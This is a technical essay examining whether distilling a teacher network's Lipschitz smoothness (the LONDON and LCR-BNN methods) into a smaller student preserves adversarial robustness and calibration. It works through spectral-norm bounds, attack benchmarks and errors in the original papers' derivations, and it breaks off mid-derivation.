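# Passing a teacher network's smoothness to a smaller student by distillation, and whether robustness and calibration survive compression

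## Background: smoothness, distillation, attacks and calibration

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, that has already been trained. The student takes less computation to run, which matters on a phone or in a car, and it is often more accurate than a network of the same size trained on the labels alone. Besides accuracy, the properties worth preserving include smoothness (giving nearly the same output for nearly the same input), adversarial robustness (staying accurate when somebody alters the input to cause errors), and calibration (stating confidence that matches how often the classifier is right). In 2021 researchers proposed a way to pass a teacher's smoothness directly to its student, hoping that this would pass on robustness too.

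### Smoothness and the Lipschitz constant

The networks in question work in layers. Layer k takes a vector h, multiplies it by a weight matrix Wₖ, adds a fixed vector bₖ and applies a simple non-linear function ρ to each entry:

fₖ(h) = ρ(Wₖh + bₖ)

The most common ρ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. The last layer, which usually has no ρ, gives one score per class, called a logit. The prediction is the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between the two highest logits. Convolutional layers, the standard kind for images, fit the same description because a convolution is multiplication by a very large matrix with many repeated entries.

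A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f. It is global if the inequality holds for all inputs, and local if it holds only near one input. The difference can be large. The function x² has no global constant, since it gets steeper without end, but between 0.5 and 1.5 its constant is 3 and between 9.5 and 10.5 it is 21. Those numbers are the largest slopes on each interval, and the same is true of networks: the Lipschitz constant is the largest stretching factor of the Jacobian matrix, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input entry.

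For a single matrix W the largest stretching factor is the spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, equal to the largest singular value of W. From the spectral norms of the layers one gets a bound for the whole network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave an early version, and the proof is short. Take two inputs h and h′ to one layer. The vector b cancels in the difference, and the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so

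‖fₖ(h) − fₖ(h′)‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ(h − h′)‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖₂·‖h − h′‖.

Apply this to the first layer, then to the second with the first layer's outputs as its inputs, and so on up to the last layer, K. The factors multiply:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, called the product bound. Szegedy and colleagues computed the factors for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is nearly 800,000, though the network's true constant can be far lower.

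Most other parts of real networks also have finite Lipschitz constants. Max-pooling has a constant of at most 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature, contributes a factor that depends on its learned scale and on the variance it divides by, so a calculation from the weight matrices alone omits this factor. A residual block adds its input back to its output, and if the inner part has constant L, the block's constant is at most 1 + L. Self-attention is the exception. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that the standard dot-product form used in transformers has no finite global constant, only local ones.

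We use bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant because the exact value is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their result is for the Euclidean norm, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends it to the other p-norms. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) proves that, for two common non-Euclidean norms, it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension.

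The spectral norm of one layer, by contrast, is cheap. The usual method is power iteration:

1. Pick a random vector v of length 1.
2. Replace v by WᵀWv, rescale it to length 1, and repeat.
3. Take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of ‖W‖₂.

Each round pulls v towards the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and v starts halfway between the two axes. The estimate is 2.236 at the start, 2.984 after one round and 2.9998 after two, against a true value of 3. Convergence is slower when the second singular value is close to the first. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a guaranteed upper bound must include an allowance for the remaining error. For convolutions, Scaman and Virmaux showed that automatic differentiation, the routine that already computes gradients in training, can compute WᵀWv without writing out the matrix.

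### The distillation loss

The standard form of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, and they added a temperature T to it:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures flatten the result. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 4. Flattening matters because much of what a good teacher has learned is in the small probabilities. In their example, an image of a BMW has only a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

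Write v for the teacher's logits, z for the student's, y for the true label and H for cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between two distributions. The loss is

α·T²·H(softmax(v/T), softmax(z/T)) + (1 − α)·H(y, softmax(z)).

The weight α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the labels, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels. The factor T² compensates for the gradients of the teacher term, which shrink as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

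On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained without any regularisation, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at temperature T = 20. In another experiment, the student's training data contained no 3s. After one bias term was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student can therefore learn a teacher's behaviour on kinds of input missing from its training data, which gives some reason to hope that distillation can transfer more than accuracy. However, the loss compares outputs only at the training inputs, and two networks can agree at all of those points but have very different slopes there.

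### Attacks and robust accuracy

Slopes matter because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes the classifier go wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in a 2013 paper. For every network and sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. A precise definition needs a limit on the attacker, normally a radius ε and a way of measuring distance. An adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is then any valid input within ε of x that the network puts in a different class. The usual measures are Euclidean distance and ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical ℓ∞ radius for small colour images is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

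To find such inputs, an attacker follows the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast method that does this in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small steps:

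x ← Π(x + a·sign(∇ₓ loss))

Here a is the step size, and Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed input whenever a step leaves the allowed region. The attacker usually starts from a random point in that region and may restart several times. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, and it is hard to interpret unless the attack and radius are also reported.

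Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual form. An inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true share of safe inputs, and with a weak attack it can be far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and others to the scale of the logits. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and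 gives PGD no direction to follow. In one published defence, dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack work again. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recount that "defensive distillation", which distils a network into itself, was a prominent defence until Carlini and Wagner broke it.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. They ran the set on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the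 ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defence models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it as a testbed.

### From smoothness to a guarantee

A Lipschitz constant offers something no attack can, a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. The argument here follows Tsuzuku and colleagues. Suppose the vector of all logits together is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, and the network predicts class c at input x with margin m. Add a perturbation δ. The logit vector moves by some vector d, with ‖d‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖. Let p be the change in the logit of c and r the change in the logit of any rival. The gap between them changes by p − r, and

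(p − r)² ≤ 2(p² + r²) ≤ 2‖d‖².

So the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. It was at least m to begin with, and it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < m/(√2·L).

No perturbation shorter than this can change the prediction. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L limits the change in all the logits jointly, so if the logit for c falls by the full amount, the rival's logit cannot rise. A local constant also works if it holds throughout the ball of that radius.

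With m = 2 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. A radius of 0.14 allows a change of about 36 brightness levels to one value, or about two thirds of a level to every value at once. The latter is far less than the 8 levels per value that ℓ∞ attacks are usually allowed.

The guarantee depends on the ratio of m to L. Doubling every logit doubles both without changing the network's decisions, so a small L helps only if the margin has not shrunk along with it. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small image classifier to widen its margins relative to a computed upper bound on L, which raised the median guaranteed radius from 0.012 under ordinary training to 1.02. A small enough bound on L rules out adversarial examples within the radius, but a large bound does not show that any exist.

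### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the softmax probability of the class it predicts. The classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE), now the most common summary. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

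ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For example, suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above 0.5. Forty predictions have confidence 0.4, and 18 of them are right, so the accuracy is 0.45 and the gap is 0.05. The other 60 have confidence 0.9, and 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

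The usual way to correct calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T, chosen on held-out data, before applying the softmax. Distillation uses the same parameter to soften both networks' outputs during training, whereas here it corrects the confidence of a trained network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that accuracy stays the same. Robustness does too, because the division changes no decision on any input, attacked or clean, and shrinks m and L by the same factor. Two networks can therefore be equally robust even if only one is well calibrated.

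### The hope, link by link

The hope behind smoothness distillation is that a student which copies its teacher's smoothness also gets its robustness. The proposal of 2021 was a norm-matching loss, which penalises differences between estimated layer norms of teacher and student. To get from there to a robust student, several things have to be true:

- The teacher is smooth and robust in the first place. Ordinary training does not ensure this, as the experiments of 2013 showed.
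- The norms that the loss compares are good estimates of the layers' spectral norms.
- Training on the loss really brings the student's norms close to the teacher's, although the student has fewer or narrower layers.
- Similar layer norms mean similar Lipschitz constants near real inputs, and not merely similar product bounds.
- The student's margins stay wide enough for its Lipschitz constant.

Calibration hangs on none of these links, so whether it survives in the smaller network is a matter for separate measurement.

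## The loss that matches layer norms, and what it was shown to do

*Lipschitz Continuity Guided Knowledge Distillation* (Shang, Duan and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, October 2021) introduced the norm-matching loss as part of a method called LONDON. Many distillation methods already compared the features of the teacher and student, meaning the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. FitNets, for example, trains a middle layer of the student to reproduce the output of a middle layer of the teacher.

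Shang and colleagues object that such methods treat networks as black boxes and pick the features to compare by rule of thumb. The student copies what the teacher does on the training inputs and may miss the qualities that make the teacher good. They chose instead to copy the Lipschitz constant, a property of the network as a function. Other researchers had limited the constant to smooth one of the two networks used in training image generators and to defend classifiers against attacks. Some theoretical bounds on a network's error on new data also depend on it.

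Like feature matching, LONDON works from features, but it uses a batch of them to estimate each block's norm and keeps only that number. The student's norms can then be compared directly with the teacher's even when the student's layers are narrower, which isn't possible with feature vectors of different lengths. Two blocks with equal norms can compute entirely different things, so LONDON also needs the ordinary distillation loss and the labels.

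### The loss and one training step

Divide both networks into K blocks, so that each block of the teacher has a partner in the student. A block may be one layer or a whole residual block, which Shang and colleagues treat as if it were a single matrix. Write tᵢ for the teacher's value at block i and sᵢ for the student's. Each value is the largest eigenvalue of a transmitting matrix, a small matrix computed from the features that enter and leave the block, and it estimates the square of the block's spectral norm. (Shang and colleagues call it the spectral norm itself, but their definition lacks a square root.) The loss is then

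norm loss = Σ ((tᵢ − sᵢ) / β^(K−1−i))², summed over i = 1, …, K−1

total loss = (λ/2)·(norm loss) + (distillation loss) + (cross-entropy with the true labels).

Because β is greater than 1, the divisor is largest for the earliest block and falls to 1 at block K−1, which gives later blocks more weight. The setting λ controls how much weight the norms get relative to the other two terms.

The sum leaves out the last layer, but the product bound includes that layer's spectral norm. A student could therefore match its teacher exactly on every compared block and still have a different bound.

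One training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of training inputs through both networks and keep the features before and after each block.
2. Scale each feature vector to length 1 and compute a transmitting matrix for every compared block in each network.
3. Use power iteration to get tᵢ and sᵢ.
4. Compute the total loss and its gradient, and adjust the student's weights. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

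Power iteration consists of multiplications and divisions, so automatic differentiation can compute gradients through it, and the norm loss can be minimized like any other loss term.

### What the gradient does to the student

For example, a student might have three layers, two of them compared, with β = 2. If the teacher's values are 9 and 4 and the student's are 4 and 6, block 1 contributes ((9 − 4)/2)² = 6.25 to the norm loss, and block 2 contributes ((4 − 6)/1)² = 4.

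Training lowers this loss by raising the student's value at block 1 from 4 towards 9, which makes that block less smooth, and lowering its value at block 2 from 6 towards 4, which makes that block smoother. The loss therefore makes a student smoother only where the teacher is already smoother. The values estimate squared norms, so the two blocks contribute a factor of √(4 × 6) ≈ 4.9 to the student's product bound and √(9 × 4) = 6 to the teacher's. A perfect match would raise the student's bound by 22%.

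Shang and colleagues explain the method's success through the gradient of the loss. Differentiating the norm part of the total loss with respect to the student's value at block i gives

−λ·(tᵢ − sᵢ) / β^(2(K−1−i)).

The divisor is squared in the gradient because it is inside the square in the loss. Shang and colleagues mistakenly print it only once, as β^(K−1−i), which makes earlier blocks appear to get more weight than they do. In the example, with λ = 1, the correct derivatives are −1.25 at block 1 and 2 at block 2, so the loss pushes harder on block 2. With the divisor printed once, they would be −2.5 and 2, and block 1 would appear to get the stronger push. The discrepancy is larger in deeper networks. At β = 2, a block four places before the last compared block gets 1/256 of that block's weight in the gradient, rather than the 1/16 given by the printed formula.

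To get from the student's value to its weights, they multiply by u·vᵀ, where v is the input direction that the block's matrix W stretches most and u is the direction of the result. Adding a little of u·vᵀ to W raises its largest singular value. This step is also approximate. It omits the factor of twice the norm that comes from differentiating a squared norm, and it omits the effect of earlier blocks' weights on the features that enter a block. Shang and colleagues ran their experiments in PyTorch, which differentiates the loss itself, so these errors probably affect their explanation but not their results.

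Shang and colleagues interpret the gradient as that of ordinary distillation plus a regulariser, a term that keeps the weights from fitting the training data too closely. Its strength at each block adapts to the remaining gap between teacher and student. This interpretation is correct, and it also holds with the corrected divisor. But common regularisers such as weight decay always pull towards smaller weights, whereas this one pulls the student's values up or down towards the teacher's and stops when they match. They also write that the method keeps the student out of local minima. The gradient does not show this, because adding a term to a loss can create local minima as well as remove them.

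### A version for binary networks that compares ratios

A year later, *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to networks in which every weight and feature is either 1 or −1, so each takes one bit of storage instead of 32. To train such a network, one keeps a set of full-precision weights, adjusts them by small amounts, and uses their signs whenever the network runs. The paper's method, LCR-BNN, compares the binary network with its own full-precision counterpart instead of a separate teacher, so the reference changes during training.

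Shang and colleagues first tried spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but it failed on binary networks. They blame the extreme sparsity of binary matrices. The failure may well have another cause, because a matrix of 1s and −1s contains no zeros and power iteration works on it as on any other matrix.

Their own loss uses the same matrix as LONDON, now called a retention matrix. Write fᵢ for the full-precision value at block i and bᵢ for the binary one:

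norm loss = Σ ((bᵢ/fᵢ − 1)·β^(i−K))², summed over i = 1, …, K−1

As before, the full loss adds λ/2 times this sum to the cross-entropy with the labels. The table applies both losses to the values used above, with the teacher's values in place of the full-precision ones. The gradients are with respect to the student's (or binary network's) value at λ = 1, and a negative gradient means training raises that value.

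| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value (teacher or full precision) | 9 | 4 |
| Value in the compressed network | 4 | 6 |
| LONDON, term in the loss | 6.25 | 4 |
| LONDON, gradient | −1.25 | 2 |
| LCR-BNN, term in the loss | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| LCR-BNN, gradient | −0.004 | 0.031 |

In LONDON, block 1 makes up most of the loss because its values are large. LCR-BNN uses a ratio, which removes the scale. Block 1 is 56% too low and block 2 is 50% too high, so their errors are similar, and the depth weight makes block 2 count for more. The ratio also penalizes values above the reference more heavily than values below it. Before depth weighting, a block at half its reference value adds 0.25 to the loss and a block at double adds 1. The penalty for being too smooth never exceeds 1, while the penalty for being too rough has no limit. LCR-BNN therefore somewhat favours smoothness, though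 it still raises a value that is below its reference.

The printed gradient is also wrong here, and the error is more serious. Its coefficient is −λ·β^(i−K)·fᵢ/bᵢ, which is not zero when the values match and never changes sign, so following it would raise the norm of every block without end. The correct coefficient, with the reference held fixed, is λ·β^(2(i−K))·(bᵢ/fᵢ − 1)/fᵢ, which is zero when the values match.

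### What LONDON did for accuracy

The main test of LONDON used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Shang and colleagues used seven teacher-student pairs. In some, the student is a shallower or narrower version of the teacher, and in others it has a different design. The table gives test errors in percent and, after each network's name, its number of parameters in millions. "Best rival" is the lowest error among seven other distillation methods, all of which compare features or gradients.

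| Pair | Teacher | Student | Teacher error | Student, labels only | Ordinary distillation | Best rival | LONDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | WideResNet 28-4 (5.87) | WideResNet 16-4 (2.77) | 21.09 | 22.72 | 21.69 | 20.89 | 20.33 |
| (b) | WideResNet 28-4 (5.87) | WideResNet 28-2 (1.47) | 21.09 | 24.88 | 23.43 | 21.79 | 20.71 |
| (c) | WideResNet 28-4 (5.87) | WideResNet 16-2 (0.70) | 21.09 | 27.32 | 26.47 | 24.08 | 23.46 |
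| (d) | WideResNet 28-4 (5.87) | ResNet-56 (0.86) | 21.09 | 27.68 | 26.76 | 24.44 | 23.78 |
| (e) | PyramidNet-200 (26.84) | WideResNet 28-4 (5.87) | 15.57 | 21.09 | 20.97 | 17.80 | 17.54 |
| (f) | PyramidNet-200 (26.84) | PyramidNet-110 (3.91) | 15.57 | 22.58 | 21.68 | 18.89 | 18.21 |
| (g) | PyramidNet-200 (26.84) | ResNet-56 (0.86) | 15.57 | 27.68 | 26.82 | 24.49 | 23.52 |

LONDON has the lowest student error in every row, 1.36 to 3.47 percentage points below ordinary distillation and 0.26 to 1.08 below the best rival method. Its errors are at least 1.85 points below those of the rival that matches input gradients. The figures are averages over five runs, but Shang and colleagues give no spread and took some of the rivals' results from earlier papers, which leaves real doubt about a lead as small as the one in pair (e).

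They also varied λ for the first four pairs, trying five values between 0.1 and 6.4 as well as 0. The table gives the test error at the smallest and largest of these values and the lowest error reached at any of them:

| Pair | Norm loss off (λ = 0) | λ = 0.1 | Lowest error | λ at the lowest error | λ = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 21.69 | 21.36 | 20.33 | 3.2 | 21.87 |
| (b) | 23.43 | 22.04 | 21.48 | 3.2 | 22.35 |
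| (c) | 26.47 | 24.39 | 23.56 | 1.6 | 24.87 |
| (d) | 27.68 | 24.18 | 23.78 | 3.2 | 25.22 |

These numbers do not fully agree with the main results. The best error for pair (b) is 21.48 here but 20.71 in the main comparison. Using 21.48 cuts the lead over the best rival from 1.08 points to 0.31, and the student no longer beats its teacher, which Shang and colleagues single out as one of two especially impressive results on CIFAR-100. The error for pair (c) also differs, by 0.10 points. For pair (d), the error given at λ = 0 is that of a student trained on labels alone. Setting λ to 0 removes the norm loss but should leave ordinary distillation, whose error is 26.76, so the norm loss improves that pair by about 3 points rather than 3.9.

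For pairs (a) and (d), the main comparison reports the lowest error found by varying λ. Shang and colleagues mention no separate validation images for CIFAR-100, so they may have chosen λ on the test set, which would make LONDON look slightly better than it is. Much of the gain in pairs (b), (c) and (d) is already there at λ = 0.1, and raising λ 32-fold to 3.2 lowers the error by less than another point. At λ = 6.4 the error rises again in all four pairs, and in pair (a) it is higher than with ordinary distillation. Shang and colleagues suggest that putting too much weight on the norms keeps the student from matching finer features.

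On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 student trained with the norm-matching loss and a ResNet-152 teacher had an error of 21.12%. The student's error was 22.85% with ordinary distillation and 21.65% with the best competing method, while the teacher's was 21.69%. When ResNet-50 taught MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the norm-matching loss gave an error of 27.64%. The best competing method gave 28.61%, and ordinary distillation gave 31.42%, slightly worse than training on the labels alone.

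Gains were smaller on other tasks. In object detection on the PASCAL VOC photographs, LONDON raised a ResNet-18 student's mean average precision (higher is better) from 71.61 without distillation to 73.82, compared with 73.08 for the best rival method. A MobileNet student rose from 67.58 to 69.09, compared with 68.63 for the best rival. In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. LONDON raised it from 71.79 to 73.62 for ResNet-18 and from 68.44 to 71.97 for MobileNet, and both final scores were about 0.4 above the best rival's.

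The evidence for regularisation is two training curves for pair (b). Training accuracy is about the same with and without the norm loss, but test accuracy is higher with it, so the loss seems to reduce overfitting, at least in that pair.

These results cover only accuracy on clean images. Shang and colleagues did not test their students against adversarial attacks, measure calibration, or report a student's Lipschitz constant after training or the final gap between the compared norms. We therefore don't know whether the students ended up as smooth as their teachers, or whether copying the teachers' smoothness caused the gains. If a student's norms started below the teacher's, this loss would have made the student rougher, and the published accuracies would be compatible with that. The paper names a public code repository, which should make these measurements possible, but there appears to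 be no published replication.

### What LCR-BNN did on corrupted images

LCR-BNN comes closer to testing robustness. Shang and colleagues added its loss to existing methods for training binary networks and tested the results on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet validation images with 19 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. Mean corruption error, where lower is better, fell from 89.2 to 84.9 for IR-Net and from 87.5 to 84.8 for RBNN. They also list ReActNet at 87.0, but the improved result beside it is again IR-Net's 84.9, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding the loss to ReActNet.

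Drops of 4.3 and 2.7 points are encouraging, but they are not comparable with results from tests that leave the network unchanged, because Shang and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained its final part before testing. They also used only the highest of the five severity levels. More importantly, corruptions such as noise and fog are not designed to fool a particular network, so a classifier can cope well with them and still fail against a deliberate attack such as PGD.

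The gains in clean accuracy were modest. On ImageNet, a binary ResNet-18 trained with IR-Net improved from 58.1% to 59.6%, and ReActNet improved from 69.4% to 69.8%. On CIFAR-10, IR-Net's ResNet-18 improved from 91.5% to 91.8%. That 0.3-point gain is a safer estimate than the one from the study of λ, where ResNet-18 rose from 85.9% at λ = 0 to 91.8% at λ = 8. A run at λ = 0 should be close to the underlying method, which already reaches 91.5%, so most of the larger gain must come from a weaker starting point. Training takes about 20% longer with the extra loss, but the finished network runs at the same speed.

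### An ordinary teacher, or a smoother one

A student can only copy the smoothness its teacher has. For ImageNet, Shang and colleagues used pretrained teachers from PyTorch's library, whose standard models are trained in the ordinary way. They describe no step to make any teacher smooth or robust. *Out of Thin Air (2023)*, on distilling robustness without the original data, cites earlier work claiming that robust networks have smaller Lipschitz constants than ordinary ones. If so, LONDON copied larger norms than a robust network would have.

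A theorem in *MMT-ARD* (2025), a paper on distilling several robust teachers into one student, helps to show why this matters. Suppose each of the student's logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_S, and at an input x each differs from the teachers' weighted average by at most Δ. For any perturbation no longer than ε,

student's margin after the perturbation ≥ (average teacher margin at x) − 2Δ − 2·L_S·ε.

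Here the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. In the proof, the true class's logit and a rival's can each be off by Δ, which reduces the margin by up to 2Δ. The perturbation can then move each logit by up to L_S·ε in the wrong direction, which reduces the margin by up to another 2L_S·ε. With an average teacher margin of 2, Δ = 0.3 and L_S = 10, the prediction is safe for ε below 1.4/20 = 0.07. The teachers' own Lipschitz constants do not appear in the bound. For given margins and a given mismatch, the guarantee improves only when the student's constant falls, so copying a large constant from an ordinary teacher does not improve it.

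One alternative is to smooth the teacher and then distil in the ordinary way. Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) did this in *Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training for Knowledge Distillation* to improve the student's accuracy. In their view, a good teacher reports how likely each label really is. If an image could reasonably be a cat or a dog, the student learns more from a teacher that spreads its probability over both. Ordinary training instead rewards the teacher for putting all its probability on the one label given. For a simplified model of images made up of patches, the paper proves a limit on how far a fully trained teacher's outputs can be from the true probabilities. One term in this limit grows with the Lipschitz constant of the teacher's feature extractor, and another grows with the extractor's sensitivity to changes such as rotation or mirroring.

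The SoTeacher method therefore adds two penalties to the teacher's training. One is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the teacher's layers, measured in the 1-norm because that is quick to compute exactly. The other penalises predictions that differ from the average of the teacher's earlier predictions on the same image. Neither requires changing the distillation loss, and training the teacher takes about 5% longer.

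Training the teacher with both penalties raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.73% to 74.35% and lowered the teacher's from 76.38% to 74.95%, with a WideResNet 40-2 teacher and a narrower student of equal depth. The student reached 74.34% with the Lipschitz penalty alone and 73.81% with the consistency penalty alone, so the Lipschitz penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain in this pair. The largest improvement was for a ShuffleNetV2 student of a ResNet teacher, from 74.86% to 77.24%, and either penalty alone produced more than half of that gain. On ImageNet the student gained only 0.15 points and the teacher lost 0.76. When Dong and colleagues increased the Lipschitz penalty on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the teacher got steadily worse while the student improved and then levelled off.

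SoTeacher also improved the teachers' calibration. On held-out images, the ECE of the WideResNet teacher fell from 0.113 to 0.057, and those of two other teachers fell from 0.083 to 0.037 and from 0.107 to 0.070. These teachers were trained with both penalties, so the figures do not isolate the effect of smoothness. They also do not show that a student inherits the improvement. Dong and colleagues tried their teachers with 13 other, more elaborate distillation methods and saw some gain with nearly all of them. LONDON was not among the 13, so neither paper tests a student that copies the norms of a smoothed teacher.

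*Teaching the Teacher* (2025) penalizes the sum of spectral norms in teachers whose students are short mathematical formulas found by evolutionary search. It warns that a strict global smoothness limit may be too conservative because it forces the teacher to underfit sharp features in the data.

*On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues, 2022) reused LONDON's transmitting matrix without taking target norms from a teacher. It applied the matrix to networks that learn one task after another and keep a few old examples to avoid forgetting. Such networks tend to overfit the stored examples. The added loss pulls each layer's norm towards a target that the network learns during training, and also towards zero. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 to 4.4 points across three image benchmarks. When Bonicelli and colleagues fixed the targets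 in advance, accuracy was lower than with learned targets in every comparison, and lower than with no smoothness loss in seven of eight. This shows that pulling layers towards the wrong norms can reduce accuracy, but it is not direct evidence against LONDON, because the fixed targets did not come from a teacher.

More recent work on robust students has tended to start from a robust teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for instance, penalises the squared distance between the student's features and those of a teacher that withstands attacks. This returns to the feature matching that Shang and colleagues wanted to replace.

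## Estimating a layer's norm from a batch of features

The norm-matching loss compares tᵢ and sᵢ, which should be the squared spectral norms of matching blocks. Shang and colleagues estimate each norm from the features that a batch of images produces before and after the block, rather than computing it from the weights. They rejected singular value decomposition, the textbook way to find a matrix's singular values, as impractical for convolutions and residual blocks. They also considered it unusable in training because, they say, one cannot differentiate through it. Their estimate takes little compute, but its derivation has gaps, and some of its premises cannot hold in the networks they trained.

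### The derivation

Take a batch of N images. Let the columns of a matrix F be the feature vectors that enter a block, each scaled to length 1, and let the columns of G be the vectors that leave it. If a feature vector has d entries, F has d rows and N columns. The transmitting matrix is

T = (FᵀG)ᵀ(FᵀG).

The entry of FᵀG in row i and column j is the inner product of the features entering for image i with those leaving for image j. T has N rows and N columns however wide the layer is, so power iteration on it costs little. The argument that its largest eigenvalue gives the block's norm has five steps:

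1. The block multiplies its input by a matrix W, so G = WF and T = FᵀWᵀ·FFᵀ·WF.
2. Different images give nearly orthogonal features, so FᵀF ≈ I, the identity matrix.
3. The factor FFᵀ in the middle of T therefore drops out, which leaves T ≈ FᵀWᵀWF.
4. If UᵀU = I, then UᵀHU has the same largest eigenvalue as H. With U = F and H = WᵀW, the largest eigenvalue of T is that of WᵀW.
5. That eigenvalue is the spectral norm of W.

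Step 5 omits the square root, but this is the least important problem because the error is the same for teacher and student. The method also assumes, without saying so, that the features before and after the block have the same number of entries. Otherwise, the product FᵀG does not exist. Neither of the two papers that use the matrix works through these points, but elementary linear algebra is enough to test them, and the unattributed calculations and small examples below use only that.

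### A batch covers few directions

Step 3 requires FFᵀ = I, while the assumption in step 2 gives FᵀF = I. The two are equivalent only when F is square, with as many images in the batch as entries in a feature vector. With fewer images, FFᵀ is a projection that leaves any combination of the batch's features unchanged and sends everything perpendicular to them to zero. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction for weight matrices. A matrix with orthonormal columns preserves all lengths, but one with orthonormal rows sends some vectors to zero if it has more columns than rows. In the paper on binary networks, Shang and colleagues write the identity as the feature matrix times itself, with no transpose, so the formula does not show which version they mean.

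Step 4 has a similar gap. The proof, in the supplement to the binary-network paper, multiplies by U⁻¹, which exists only if U is square. For a U with more rows than columns, the theorem weakens to an inequality: the largest eigenvalue of UᵀHU is at most that of H. For orthonormal features, the whole derivation then gives

largest eigenvalue of T = ‖FᵀWF‖₂² ≤ ‖WF‖₂² ≤ ‖W‖₂².

Two examples in two dimensions show how loose each inequality can be. Let the batch contain a single image with the feature vector e₁ = (1, 0).

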